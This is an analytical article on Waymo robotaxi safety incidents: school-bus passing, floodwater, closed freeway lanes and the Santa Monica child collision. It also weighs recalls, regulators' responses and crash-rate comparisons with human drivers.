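A human blind spot is a repeated error, so a single wrong answer doesn't establish one. Waymo records every exchange between an assistant and a car, so it could check how often its assistants misjudge school buses, but it has published no such figure. On 3 December, before the incident, NHTSA told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance at stopped school buses and to supply video of any assistant's involvement in a violation (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

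### What the assistant could see

According to Waymo's (2024) general description of their tools, its assistants can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, rewind it, and look at a three-dimensional picture of what the software detects. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't cover what was on this assistant's screen, how long the assistant looked, or why the answer was wrong.

Transmission delay is an unlikely explanation. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey suggested that a slow connection may have given the assistant outdated information, but Waymo's median delay for its US centres is about 150 milliseconds each way, and the car was standing still. Unless the question was sent just as the bus's stop arms were opening, the video would need to be many seconds old to show the bus without them out. The senator also criticised Waymo for using assistants in the Philippines who need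 only a local driving licence, but this assistant was in Michigan.

Three cars had driven past the bus before the question was sent, and a fourth passed before the answer arrived. Someone glancing at the scene might have taken the moving traffic as a sign that the bus wasn't loading. This is a guess, and the NTSB has not determined a probable cause.

Working conditions could also matter. In a letter published by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, Waymo said that it measures assistants by correctness and handling time, and that exchanges typically last seconds. Assistants who make a mistake immediately lose their certification until they have had more training. That gives them a strong incentive to be right, but measuring speed is a bad idea when the car can safely wait for an answer.

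### Why a "No" should not have been enough

The question combined two, so "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off. If the software had sent separate questions about whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether a stop arm was out, the assistant would have had to look for each, and the software could have compared both answers with its own data. If the assistant had answered that it was a school bus with no stop arm out, but the cameras showed something red sticking out of its side, the car would have had good reason to keep waiting.

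The two possible errors also have very different costs. A wrong "yes" makes a car wait until the bus leaves. A wrong "no" sends it past a place where a child may step into the road. Suppose the software is 90% sure that the signals are active, and the assistant answers such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is still

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 0.16$$

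With these invented numbers, driving on makes sense only if illegally passing a school bus is less than about five and a half times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, and it is surely far worse than that. A "No" from a second assistant would lower the probability to about 0.4%, but only if the two assistants' errors were independent. Two people looking at the same poor camera image may well make the same mistake.

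Waymo says the software can reject an assistant's advice, and cites a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The Office of Senator Markey argued that the Austin case casts doubt on this assurance. Both could be right, because a safeguard against collisions doesn't necessarily protect against a mistake about the law. Software can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect, and the path on East Oltorf Street may well have been clear. But the software had requested help because its reading of the signals was uncertain, so it had less to check the assistant's answer against.

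The November fix could not have solved this problem either, because it keeps the car stopped for a school bus with active signals, and the assistant had answered that there wasn't one.

Koopman's *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* suggests that a Waymo car arguably drops from Level 4 to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it requests help, which would make the remote assistant a driver with a duty to supervise. Waymo insists that its assistants never drive, and an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, confirmed in 2025 that its programme follows industry best practice for remote assistance. Waymo seems to have the better argument under SAE's definitions, since the assistant neither steers nor watches the road continuously. But the label matters less than the assistant's effect on the car, since one word from an assistant in Michigan was enough to start it moving.

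### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to find out whether the remedy in the 2025 recall was adequate and what caused the later incidents. A recall query can lead the agency to demand a new or wider recall, but opening one is not a finding that the fix failed (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). RQ26006 covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of Waymo's own fleet (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

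Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished updating its cars. The update therefore didn't end the problem, but this doesn't mean that the cars got worse. The faulty release was in broad use for only about nine weeks before the update was complete, whereas almost a year passed between the update and the query. Waymo's weekly mileage also rose from about two million miles in October 2025 to more than four million in February 2026. The incident totals are confidential, but if, for example, NHTSA had found 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the 50 weeks that followed, most would have come after the update even though the weekly rate had fallen by almost three quarters.

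Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has had no school bus citations since March. That is encouraging if true, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Some errors also lead to no citation, including the first case that Waymo linked to the 2025 defect, which the company knew of only from its own monitoring. A count of all the stopped school buses its cars have encountered since March, and how many they handled wrongly, would be much better evidence. Testing before release raises the same statistical question of how many encounters without an error are needed to prove a fix.

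### Should the fleet have stood down?

In a letter on 20 November 2025, the Austin school district demanded that Waymo stop service from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped service or planned to. Waymo neither stopped nor planned to. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment and respectfully declined", according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). The district asked again in January, and Atlanta's schools also asked Waymo not to offer rides at school pickup and drop-off times.

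Waymo had reasons for refusing. No car had hit anyone in these incidents, and the systems that detect pedestrians kept working while the cars passed the buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that the company believed its November update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo also says its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do. If that is right, and if passengers who can't get a Waymo go by ordinary car instead, a stand-down could put more children at risk than it protects. A reader of Koopman's article made a similar argument, asking whether worse performance in a few rare situations is acceptable if there are far fewer deaths overall.

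Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a survey-based estimate of 39.3 million illegal passes in a year, and five human drivers passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. Yet Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record at school buses was "perhaps 10x worse" than that of human drivers.

Settling this would require knowing what share of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus in Austin were Waymo cars. The district mailed more than 6,700 citations in the autumn in which it recorded 19 passes by Waymo cars, or about one Waymo pass for every 350 citations. Waymo cars did better than average if they made up more than one in 350 of those vehicles, and ten times worse, as Koopman estimates, if they made up one in 3,500. Neither side has published that share. Waymo has said only that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week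 nationwide. Both claims could be true, since Koopman judged the record up to January and Waymo's claim in December was about the updated software.

Koopman's case for standing down doesn't depend on the estimate. He argues that a person caught passing school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, and he proposes a similar points system for automated vehicles. The comparison is a little unfair, because Waymo's software drives more miles in a week than most people do in a lifetime. But taking away a licence is meant to prevent further offences, and in Waymo's case these were predictable. Only about 2% of the human drivers caught by Austin's cameras offend again, but Waymo's cars shared the same fault, so citing one did nothing to correct the others until the company changed the software.

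He also questions how much past mileage can prove. If the behaviour was new in the autumn of 2025, Waymo had built up its safety record with different software, and that record couldn't be used to predict how the new release would behave around buses. Waymo's explanation of the defect supports him. Riggs argues that software updates also let a company send one correction to every car, so the fleet shouldn't repeat the error. That is an advantage over human drivers if the correction works.

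The argument for a pause was strongest between 30 October and 17 November. Waymo knew what was wrong, had decided the fix couldn't wait for the next regular release, and still had cars on the road without it. During the rollout, its cars passed at least five more stopped school buses in Austin. Keeping cars that lacked the update away from school routes for those weeks would have been a small burden compared with the risk. After 17 November, Waymo could reasonably believe it had solved the problem, at least until the district showed it the video from 1 December.

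Waymo could also pause without parking its whole fleet for eight hours a day. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars, or using the online services that track school buses to keep robotaxis away from them. He also wants people outside the company to have a say in the decision to pause. NHTSA has asked Waymo to explain what can lead it to ground its fleet. In 2026, Waymo limited where its cars could go while it worked on two other faults, one involving flooded roads and the other closed freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA.

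## Waymo robotaxis, floodwater and closed freeways

Waymo kept its cars running at school times, but in 2026 it restricted where they could drive in response to two other hazards. After one of its robotaxis drove into floodwater, the company kept the fleet away from roads that were likely to flood. After others drove into closed freeway lanes, it stopped all freeway rides in May and again in November. Most people would expect a competent driver to stay out of deep water and coned-off lanes. The car in the flood had detected the water, but at least some of the cars on the freeways had not recognised the closure.

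### A flooded lane in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, the San Antonio area had two flash flood warnings and at least one swift-water rescue, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. An empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA on 6 May, states that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water then washed the car into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). No one was injured.

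The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, all of Waymo's cars that could drive without a person inside. Waymo described the defect as a general behaviour in which a car on a faster road might slow but not stop when it detected a flooded lane that it might not get through. The car could therefore detect a possible flood but respond wrongly, whereas in the ambulance example the software does not detect anything unusual. In San Antonio, a better water detector would have made no difference unless Waymo also changed how the car responded.

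Slowing down is a reasonable response to a large puddle, because it helps the car keep its grip and gives its sensors more time to examine the water. But if the lane is impassable, a car that only slows down still drives into the water. The car probably had room to stop. Stopping from 40 mph takes about 53 metres with gentle braking (3 m/s²) and less than half that with firm braking. Waymo didn't state how far away the water was when the software detected it, or how deep it was.

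Waymo also left the "cause" field of the report blank. The restriction to faster roads suggests that the software may have given too much weight to the risk of being hit from behind after stopping in a fast lane. If driving into a flood were 100 times as bad as stopping for shallow water, stopping would be the better choice whenever the chance of a flood was above 1%. Carrying a passenger would lower that threshold further.

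On the day of the incident, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars off fast roads when and where the flood risk was high. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall. The company also paused all service in San Antonio, its longest stoppage there so far, according to Traffic Technology Today. The final remedy was still in development on 11 May, when NHTSA acknowledged the recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) and told Waymo to describe the remedy in an amended report.

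A robotaxi can also be too cautious about water. In early May, a Waymo car stalled on North Lamar Boulevard in Austin because of water on the road, while human drivers in the next lane got through easily, according to witnesses cited by Traffic Technology Today. Any final remedy has to distinguish water that is safe to drive through from water that isn't, and the two may look much the same from a distance.

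### Thirteen entries into freeway work zones

The first freeway recall began with six incidents in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that its cars had failed to recognise signs for closed ramps and driven past them into construction zones. Road authorities had planned these closures, so Waymo could in principle have put them on its maps. A company committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had made "operational mitigations", including better awareness of closures.

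On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could find the causes. The report lists 13 entries in total, including the six in Phoenix. That is a minimum, because Waymo also considered "other events" that it doesn't describe.

Waymo said the May entries happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding some other freeway hazard, or both. In the second case, for example, a car might drive between two cones to keep its distance from a truck in the next lane. That resembles the school bus defect, in which the software prioritised getting out of the way over staying stopped. Waymo didn't say how many of the seven cars had each problem.

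The recall covered 3,871 cars, and the software remedy addressed both reasons for it. The remedy improved recognition of construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also made a car slow down when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and improved its response to emergency vehicles there. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an incident in May in which a robotaxi carrying a San Francisco couple sped through a construction zone while police chased it.

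Outside the software, Waymo improved its tracking of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered a work zone. Waymo sensibly assumed that some cars would still get in. But slowing down depends on the car detecting that it is in a work zone, and a car that has missed the signs and cones may not detect this.

Sources differ on when Waymo's cars returned to freeways. Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, while *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) puts the return in late July. Both may be right, since Waymo described the start of a gradual return and the later date may be when ordinary passengers regained freeway service.

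### The entries after the fix

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes eight more times, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall report, which Wilkins quotes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes coned off for construction.

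These three are almost certainly the cars that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates that incident to 5 November, but on 17 November KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) placed it in the previous week, which fits 9 November and not the 5th. The autumn total is 11 either way, because an entry on the 5th would already be among the first eight.

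According to Rivers, a day after the Burlingame entries, a Waymo car tried to overtake police running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them, for instance so a crew can clear the road ahead. The robotaxi briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

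The two recalls together list 24 entries, and 15 of them happened on three days (five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November). This makes it hard to accept Waymo's description of the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". Random mistakes by independent drivers would rarely cluster like this, but cars that run the same software make the same mistake when they meet the same closure. Lakkaraju and colleagues use such clustering to tell systematic errors from noise.

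Clustering also gives Waymo a chance to prevent repeat errors. If the first car to enter a closure triggers an alert, the company can reroute the rest of the fleet within minutes, even before anyone understands why the car went in. Rerouting the others doesn't help that first car or the crew working there.

The pace of entries hardly changed between spring and autumn. Waymo listed 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The rate per freeway mile may have fallen, because the fleet had grown by about 16% and freeway driving was restricted for part of the spring, but only Waymo has the mileage data needed to check.

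After the June recall, Koopman wrote in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that such failures call into question how the company validates its quick fixes. He also asked whether end-to-end machine learning made the fixes harder to get right, and why Waymo hadn't turned them into recalls from the start. The spring and autumn filings contain no evidence on the machine learning question. The autumn entries strengthen his case on validation, because cars still drove into closed lanes after the June remedy. That remedy wasn't especially quick, since Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than five weeks while it looked for causes.

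### California's order and the second pause

On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, after finding that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" by repeatedly entering active construction zones. Rides on ordinary streets could continue. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the latest incidents had come after earlier restrictions and corrective action.

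By the time the order became public on 17 November, Waymo had also paused freeway driving outside California. It had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). According to Potter, the company still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

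In June, Waymo itself decided when its cars were ready to return. Now the DMV wants evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, and it will judge whether that evidence is good enough. The DMV was right to ask about both detection and response, because a car could pass a test of recognising cones and still drive between them to avoid a truck.

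Two days after the pause became public, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles over the closed lanes. It was still working on the remedy and reported no collisions or injuries from these events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

A second recall, filed the same day, concerned people directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but then something blocked its view of the officer and there was a collision. Waymo had completed a software update for this on 6 November. The description suggests that the car stopped obeying the officer's instruction once it could no longer see the officer. If so, the fault resembles the one in Uber's software, which discarded a pedestrian's history whenever her label changed.

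### Detecting, interpreting and acting

The recall reports separate the flood from the closed freeways more clearly than the news coverage does.

| Incident | What the software recognised | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, 20 April | A flooded lane that might be impassable | Slowed and drove in |
| Phoenix, 11 and 19 April | Not the ramp-closure signs | Drove past them into work zones |
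| Bay Area, 18 May | Either no work zone, or one that it ranked below another hazard | Drove between cones into closed lanes |

The Phoenix entries fit the definition of an agent blind spot best, because the cars repeated one error and Waymo does not report that the software detected a problem. "Did not recognise" is still ambiguous. For example, a camera may have missed a sign, or the software may have read the sign without connecting it to the ramp ahead. More training pictures of signs would help with the first problem but probably not the second.

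The San Antonio incident is closer to a known unknown. The software had detected that the water might be impassable, but the car's policy didn't make it stop. Waymo's report doesn't mention a request to remote assistance. Better calibrated confidence would not have saved the car, but a rule for what to do at a given level of doubt might have.

Asking a remote assistant could also have failed, because muddy water hides the road surface and a person watching video may judge its depth no better than the software. If both would underestimate the depth, the flood is a shared blind spot, and the safe choice is for the car to stop without asking anyone.

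### Keeping the car away from what it cannot handle

Waymo's first remedy in both cases was to restrict its cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which a company allows its system to operate. In response to the flood, it excluded fast roads at times when they were likely to be under water, and in response to the closed lanes, it excluded freeways.

With a limit of this kind, the company uses a weather rule to keep its cars away from possible floods, so the cars don't have to recognise a flood or decide what to do about one. Waymo can impose the limit on the day of the incident because it only needs to know that floods are dangerous and roughly when they happen. A software repair takes weeks or months, since the software has to judge the water's depth from the look of its surface and stop the car in time, without stopping for every puddle.

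The limit also adds an option that the hand-off rule from the simulated highway lacked, which is that nobody drives there at all.

The better Waymo can predict a hazard, the less service it has to suspend. Heavy rain comes with forecasts and warnings, so Waymo could exclude certain roads at certain times. Planned closures appear in schedules, although crews may start late or put the cones somewhere else. Police traffic breaks can't be looked up in advance. Waymo's update of 6 November was apparently an attempt at a narrow restriction, since its stated purpose was to reduce exposure to closed lanes, but it failed within three days. The only remaining option was to exclude all freeways, even though most freeway miles have no construction.

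Weather rules miss floods with other causes, such as a burst water main on a dry day. They also depend on people making them broad enough, and those people can have blind spots too. Waymo told NHTSA that its April changes were "additional" restrictions, so it seems to have had some weather limits already, but these did not keep an empty car off a flooded road on a day with two flash flood warnings.

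Avoiding freeways also carries risk, because a robotaxi then takes a longer trip on ordinary streets, where it meets more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. Avoidance still seems justified for work zones, where a car at freeway speed can kill several workers at once, but it would be harder to defend if the freeway ban lasted for years.

### Would people do better?

Many human drivers have seen floodwater, slowed down and driven in, as the Waymo car did in San Antonio. The US National Weather Service, citing the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, says that more than half of flood-related drownings happen when somebody drives into hazardous floodwater. So we can't assume that any sensible person would have stopped in San Antonio.

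This doesn't establish that people are as bad as the software or worse. The drowning figure counts only deaths, so it leaves out cases like an empty robotaxi in a creek, as well as everyone who turned around. Suppose that 10,000 drivers reach a flooded road, 500 of them drive in and five drown. The death count would be the same if only those 500 had reached the road, but people would have handled the flood far worse, because all of them drove in rather than 5%. The Waymo recall report describes one entry and doesn't give the number of flooded roads its cars had met.

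Work zones are also dangerous for human drivers. About 900 people a year died in US work-zone crashes in the early 2020s, according to federal figures, and most of them were drivers and passengers. These numbers are even less comparable with Waymo's, because they include crashes in lanes that stayed open, such as a truck running into a queue, and leave out drivers who passed through the cones and hit nothing. Waymo's 24 entries are all intrusions into closed areas, and the company reported no collisions among the autumn ones.

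A rough calculation is more informative here than the crash totals. Suppose that all seven Bay Area cars entered the same closure, and that 10,000 vehicles passed it that day, 100 of them Waymo cars. Seven entries would then be 7% of the Waymo cars. At the same rate, almost 700 human drivers would have driven in among the workers, and road crews would have noticed. Even if 1,000 of the vehicles had been Waymo cars, the same rate would mean more than 60 human intrusions. These traffic numbers are invented, but it is hard to find plausible ones under which the cars did as well as people at that closure. Waymo's overall crash record doesn't change this, because a driver can be safer on average and still be much worse at one task.

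Waymo says its technology outperforms statistically comparable human benchmarks, according to Claims Journal, but its flood report and June freeway report contain no human comparison. A useful comparison for closed lanes would need the number of robotaxis and human-driven vehicles that passed a closure and the number of each that went in. A camera beside the cones could count both, as the cameras on Austin's school buses counted illegal passes.

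## Fast reaction and anticipation in the Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a nine-year-old girl crossing the street near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind another vehicle and braked sooner than an attentive person would have. This differs from the cases of the closed freeway lanes, where Waymo's cars missed the hazard or gave it too little weight. The dispute here is about whether the car should have been going more slowly before the girl came into view.

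### What happened on 24th Street

The best account so far is the NTSB's preliminary report in case HWY26FH008, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from the car and a school surveillance camera. At about 8:30 a.m., in clear, dry weather, the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left and drove north on 24th Street with nobody inside.

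Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one by the right rear door, on the side away from the robotaxi. She went round to the front of the vehicle and crossed quickly behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV that stood between her and the approaching robotaxi. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its front right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb. A Waymo remote assistant in Michigan called 911.

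She came from the car's left, so she had crossed most of its front when it hit her. With a few tenths of a second more, she might have cleared it.

The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 12 metres earlier. The car's speed of 17 mph might mean that the software was keeping it slow near a school, or just that the car was still accelerating after its turn. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

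### Where the figure of 14 mph comes from

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the company's car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so a collision at 14 mph would have had more than five times the energy.

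The model is a reference driver, a simulated person whom engineers put into the same conflict as the automated car. Waymo's established version is called NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains how it sets the driver's response time. Researchers fitted the model to people who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began, and found that a straight line described their response times:

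$$t = c + k\,r$$

Here r is the ramp-up time, roughly how long the signs of a conflict take to become clear, and c and k are constants. A child who darts out gives a short ramp-up, while a car that drifts slowly out of its lane gives a longer one. With a smaller c, the simulated driver reacts sooner and is harder for the software to beat. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* compares how often the software and the simulated driver crash, and how often each has a crash that would injure someone.

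This standard is demanding in one respect, because the simulated driver is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. But the tests cover only conflicts that another road user starts, and they measure only what the driver does after the conflict begins. In Santa Monica, the simulated human apparently approached the gap at 17 mph, the same speed as the autonomous car. If both brake at 7 m/s², the car would have to start braking about 0.3 seconds earlier than the simulated human to hit the girl at 6 mph instead of 14 mph.

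### What slowing down earlier would have done

In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects to the comparison. He argues that a careful driver adjusts to the risks of a place before any particular danger is visible, and that a child stepping out between vehicles at school drop-off time is not unusual. He makes the same point about a robotaxi from another company, Zoox, that hit an opening car door six days earlier. Zoox called the contact unavoidable, but a person who had just watched someone park might have expected the door to open and moved over. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) also reports his argument that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

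The stopping-distance formula from the Tempe crash shows what is at stake. These distances assume braking at 7 m/s², and the reaction times are illustrative:

| | Reacts in 0.2 seconds | Reacts in 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| **17 mph** | 5.6 m | 11.7 m |
| **10 mph** | 2.3 m | 5.9 m |

A slow-reacting driver at 10 mph needs almost the same distance to stop as a fast-reacting car at 17 mph, so slowing early helps about as much as reacting faster. A robotaxi can do both, and then it needs less than half that distance. Driving at 10 mph instead of 17 mph adds about nine seconds for every 100 metres of queue.

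Waymo's own figures allow a more specific estimate. At a constant braking rate, each metre of braking takes the same amount off the square of the speed. The car had enough room to get from 17 mph down to 6, so in the same room it could have stopped completely from

$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9 \text{ mph}$$

whatever the braking rate was. If the girl had appeared with the car at the same point on the road, a speed about 1 mph lower would have been enough. The 15 mph limit would have been enough too, had it applied for another 12 metres. The simulated human would have needed a bigger reduction. If the car reacted in 0.2 seconds and the human in 0.5, the human could have stopped from a little under 13 mph.

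This calculation is easy to make afterwards, and a rule requiring 15 mph beside this queue would have to apply beside every similar queue. Still, the calculation supports Koopman's argument better than Waymo's. Waymo presents the low impact speed as evidence of a safety benefit, which it probably is, but going by the same numbers, very little extra caution would have prevented the collision.

It is less clear whether human drivers would have been that cautious. Koopman describes what a careful and competent driver does, but nobody has published how fast people actually drove past the queue that morning. The school's surveillance video might show it. The *Santa Monica Daily Press* reported that, according to police, the girl crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from a crossing guard on duty. A driver might not have expected a child to cross there. Missy Cummings, a former safety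 adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should share its video, including footage of what the child was doing before she emerged.

On 28 January, NHTSA opened its own investigation, described in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time of day and the children nearby. The agency later asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones and detect groups of children. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply, so outsiders can't tell whether the software allows for a child it cannot yet detect. If it doesn't, it has an agent blind spot that faster reactions won't remove, but a single collision doesn't establish that this blind spot exists.

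ReD (Reference Driver), a newer reference driver model that Waymo (2026) introduced in June, could help settle the question. NIEON mainly models when a person reacts, whereas ReD simulates how a person forms and updates beliefs about what others will do, and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. It can also model a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. Waymo's announcement doesn't apply ReD to the Santa Monica collision, but outside researchers could try to do so because the company has released the research code for non-commercial use.

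They would have to decide how cautious a "careful and competent" driver is, and the answer depends heavily on this. Waymo has an interest in the answer. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), the research paper behind ReD, reports that four of its seven authors worked for Waymo and that the company paid Delft University of Technology for part of the research.

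### What human drivers miss

Real drivers often aren't watching the hazard. They look at phones, drive drunk or tired, and let their attention wander, as supervisors of automated cars do. Crash records can't show what each driver was looking at, but the types of crash that robotaxis mostly avoid give some idea of the mistakes people make.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types in reports from all US operators of automated driving systems with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human-driven ones. Single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, also made up a much smaller share. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead, whereas for human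 drivers the two are equally common.

This is consistent with people failing to notice an oncoming car before turning, leaving the road, or noticing too late that the traffic ahead has stopped. A machine with sensors on all sides and constant attention should be good at avoiding these mistakes. The comparison can't establish that robotaxis crash less often, because the share of one kind of crash can fall when other kinds become more common. But it doesn't require mileage data, which most operators don't publish.

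### Crash rates over 271 million miles

For rates, the largest comparison is Waymo's own, which the company published on 24 September 2026, according to its blog. It covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts every crash in which its car was involved, whoever was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
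|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, where the benchmark predicts 93. The Santa Monica collision is presumably one of the seven.

To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers took police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where the company operates and divided them by the miles people drove there, excluding freeways. They gave more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. They also raised the injury benchmark because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Even without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would be 74% lower.

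Waymo had about three serious crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. With so few crashes, chance could affect the estimated reduction. A standard 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving automated cars from 2021 to 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would not have reported 78% of them to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that people would or might have reported, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%).

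For some road users, there are too few crashes to compare Waymo reliably with human drivers. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but that estimate is based on three crashes, and its interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. In Waymo's larger dataset, crashes that injured cyclists were 86% less common.

### How much the benchmark matters

The two comparisons differ most for Austin, where Teoh and colleagues found Waymo's overall crash rate 3% higher than the human rate, while Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes. But the IIHS figure for Austin is based on only two Waymo crashes. The difference for San Francisco is harder to attribute to chance. The IIHS found Waymo's overall crash rate 35% lower there, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Part of the reason is that Waymo's human benchmark for the city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles,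 while the IIHS's is 1.27. Unreported crashes explain only a small part of that gap. The IIHS counted the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places around the bay, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use, and dense city streets have more crashes.

Waymo's approach seems better in principle, because a robotaxi in the middle of San Francisco should be compared with the people driving around it. But the result then depends on adjustments that few readers can check. A cautious reader can compare Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 with the lower IIHS benchmark, and the robotaxis still do about 47% better.

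Differences in road type also complicate comparisons with human drivers. Crashes tend to be milder on slow roads, and nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also note that Waymo's cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Both comparisons leave out freeways, so neither covers the cars that drove into closed freeway lanes.

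Empty robotaxis also make the injury figures look better, since nobody inside can get hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone. It can't explain the whole advantage, because Waymo's airbag crashes are also down, by 82%, and airbags open whether or not anyone is on board.

Much of the evidence comes from Waymo. The company wrote the larger study, and the IIHS had to rely on its mileage data. Operators also write the crash reports, and their wording can influence readers. When Jang had a language model classify the reports, it identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 cases where the recorded points of contact showed that it was. However, Waymo publishes its data for others to check, and companies must report every crash with an alleged injury. In 2025,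 the newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and judged that the one most clearly the company's fault was caused by a wheel coming off, not by the software.

Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars were involved in three, that would be half the human rate, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer by chance about 15% of the time.

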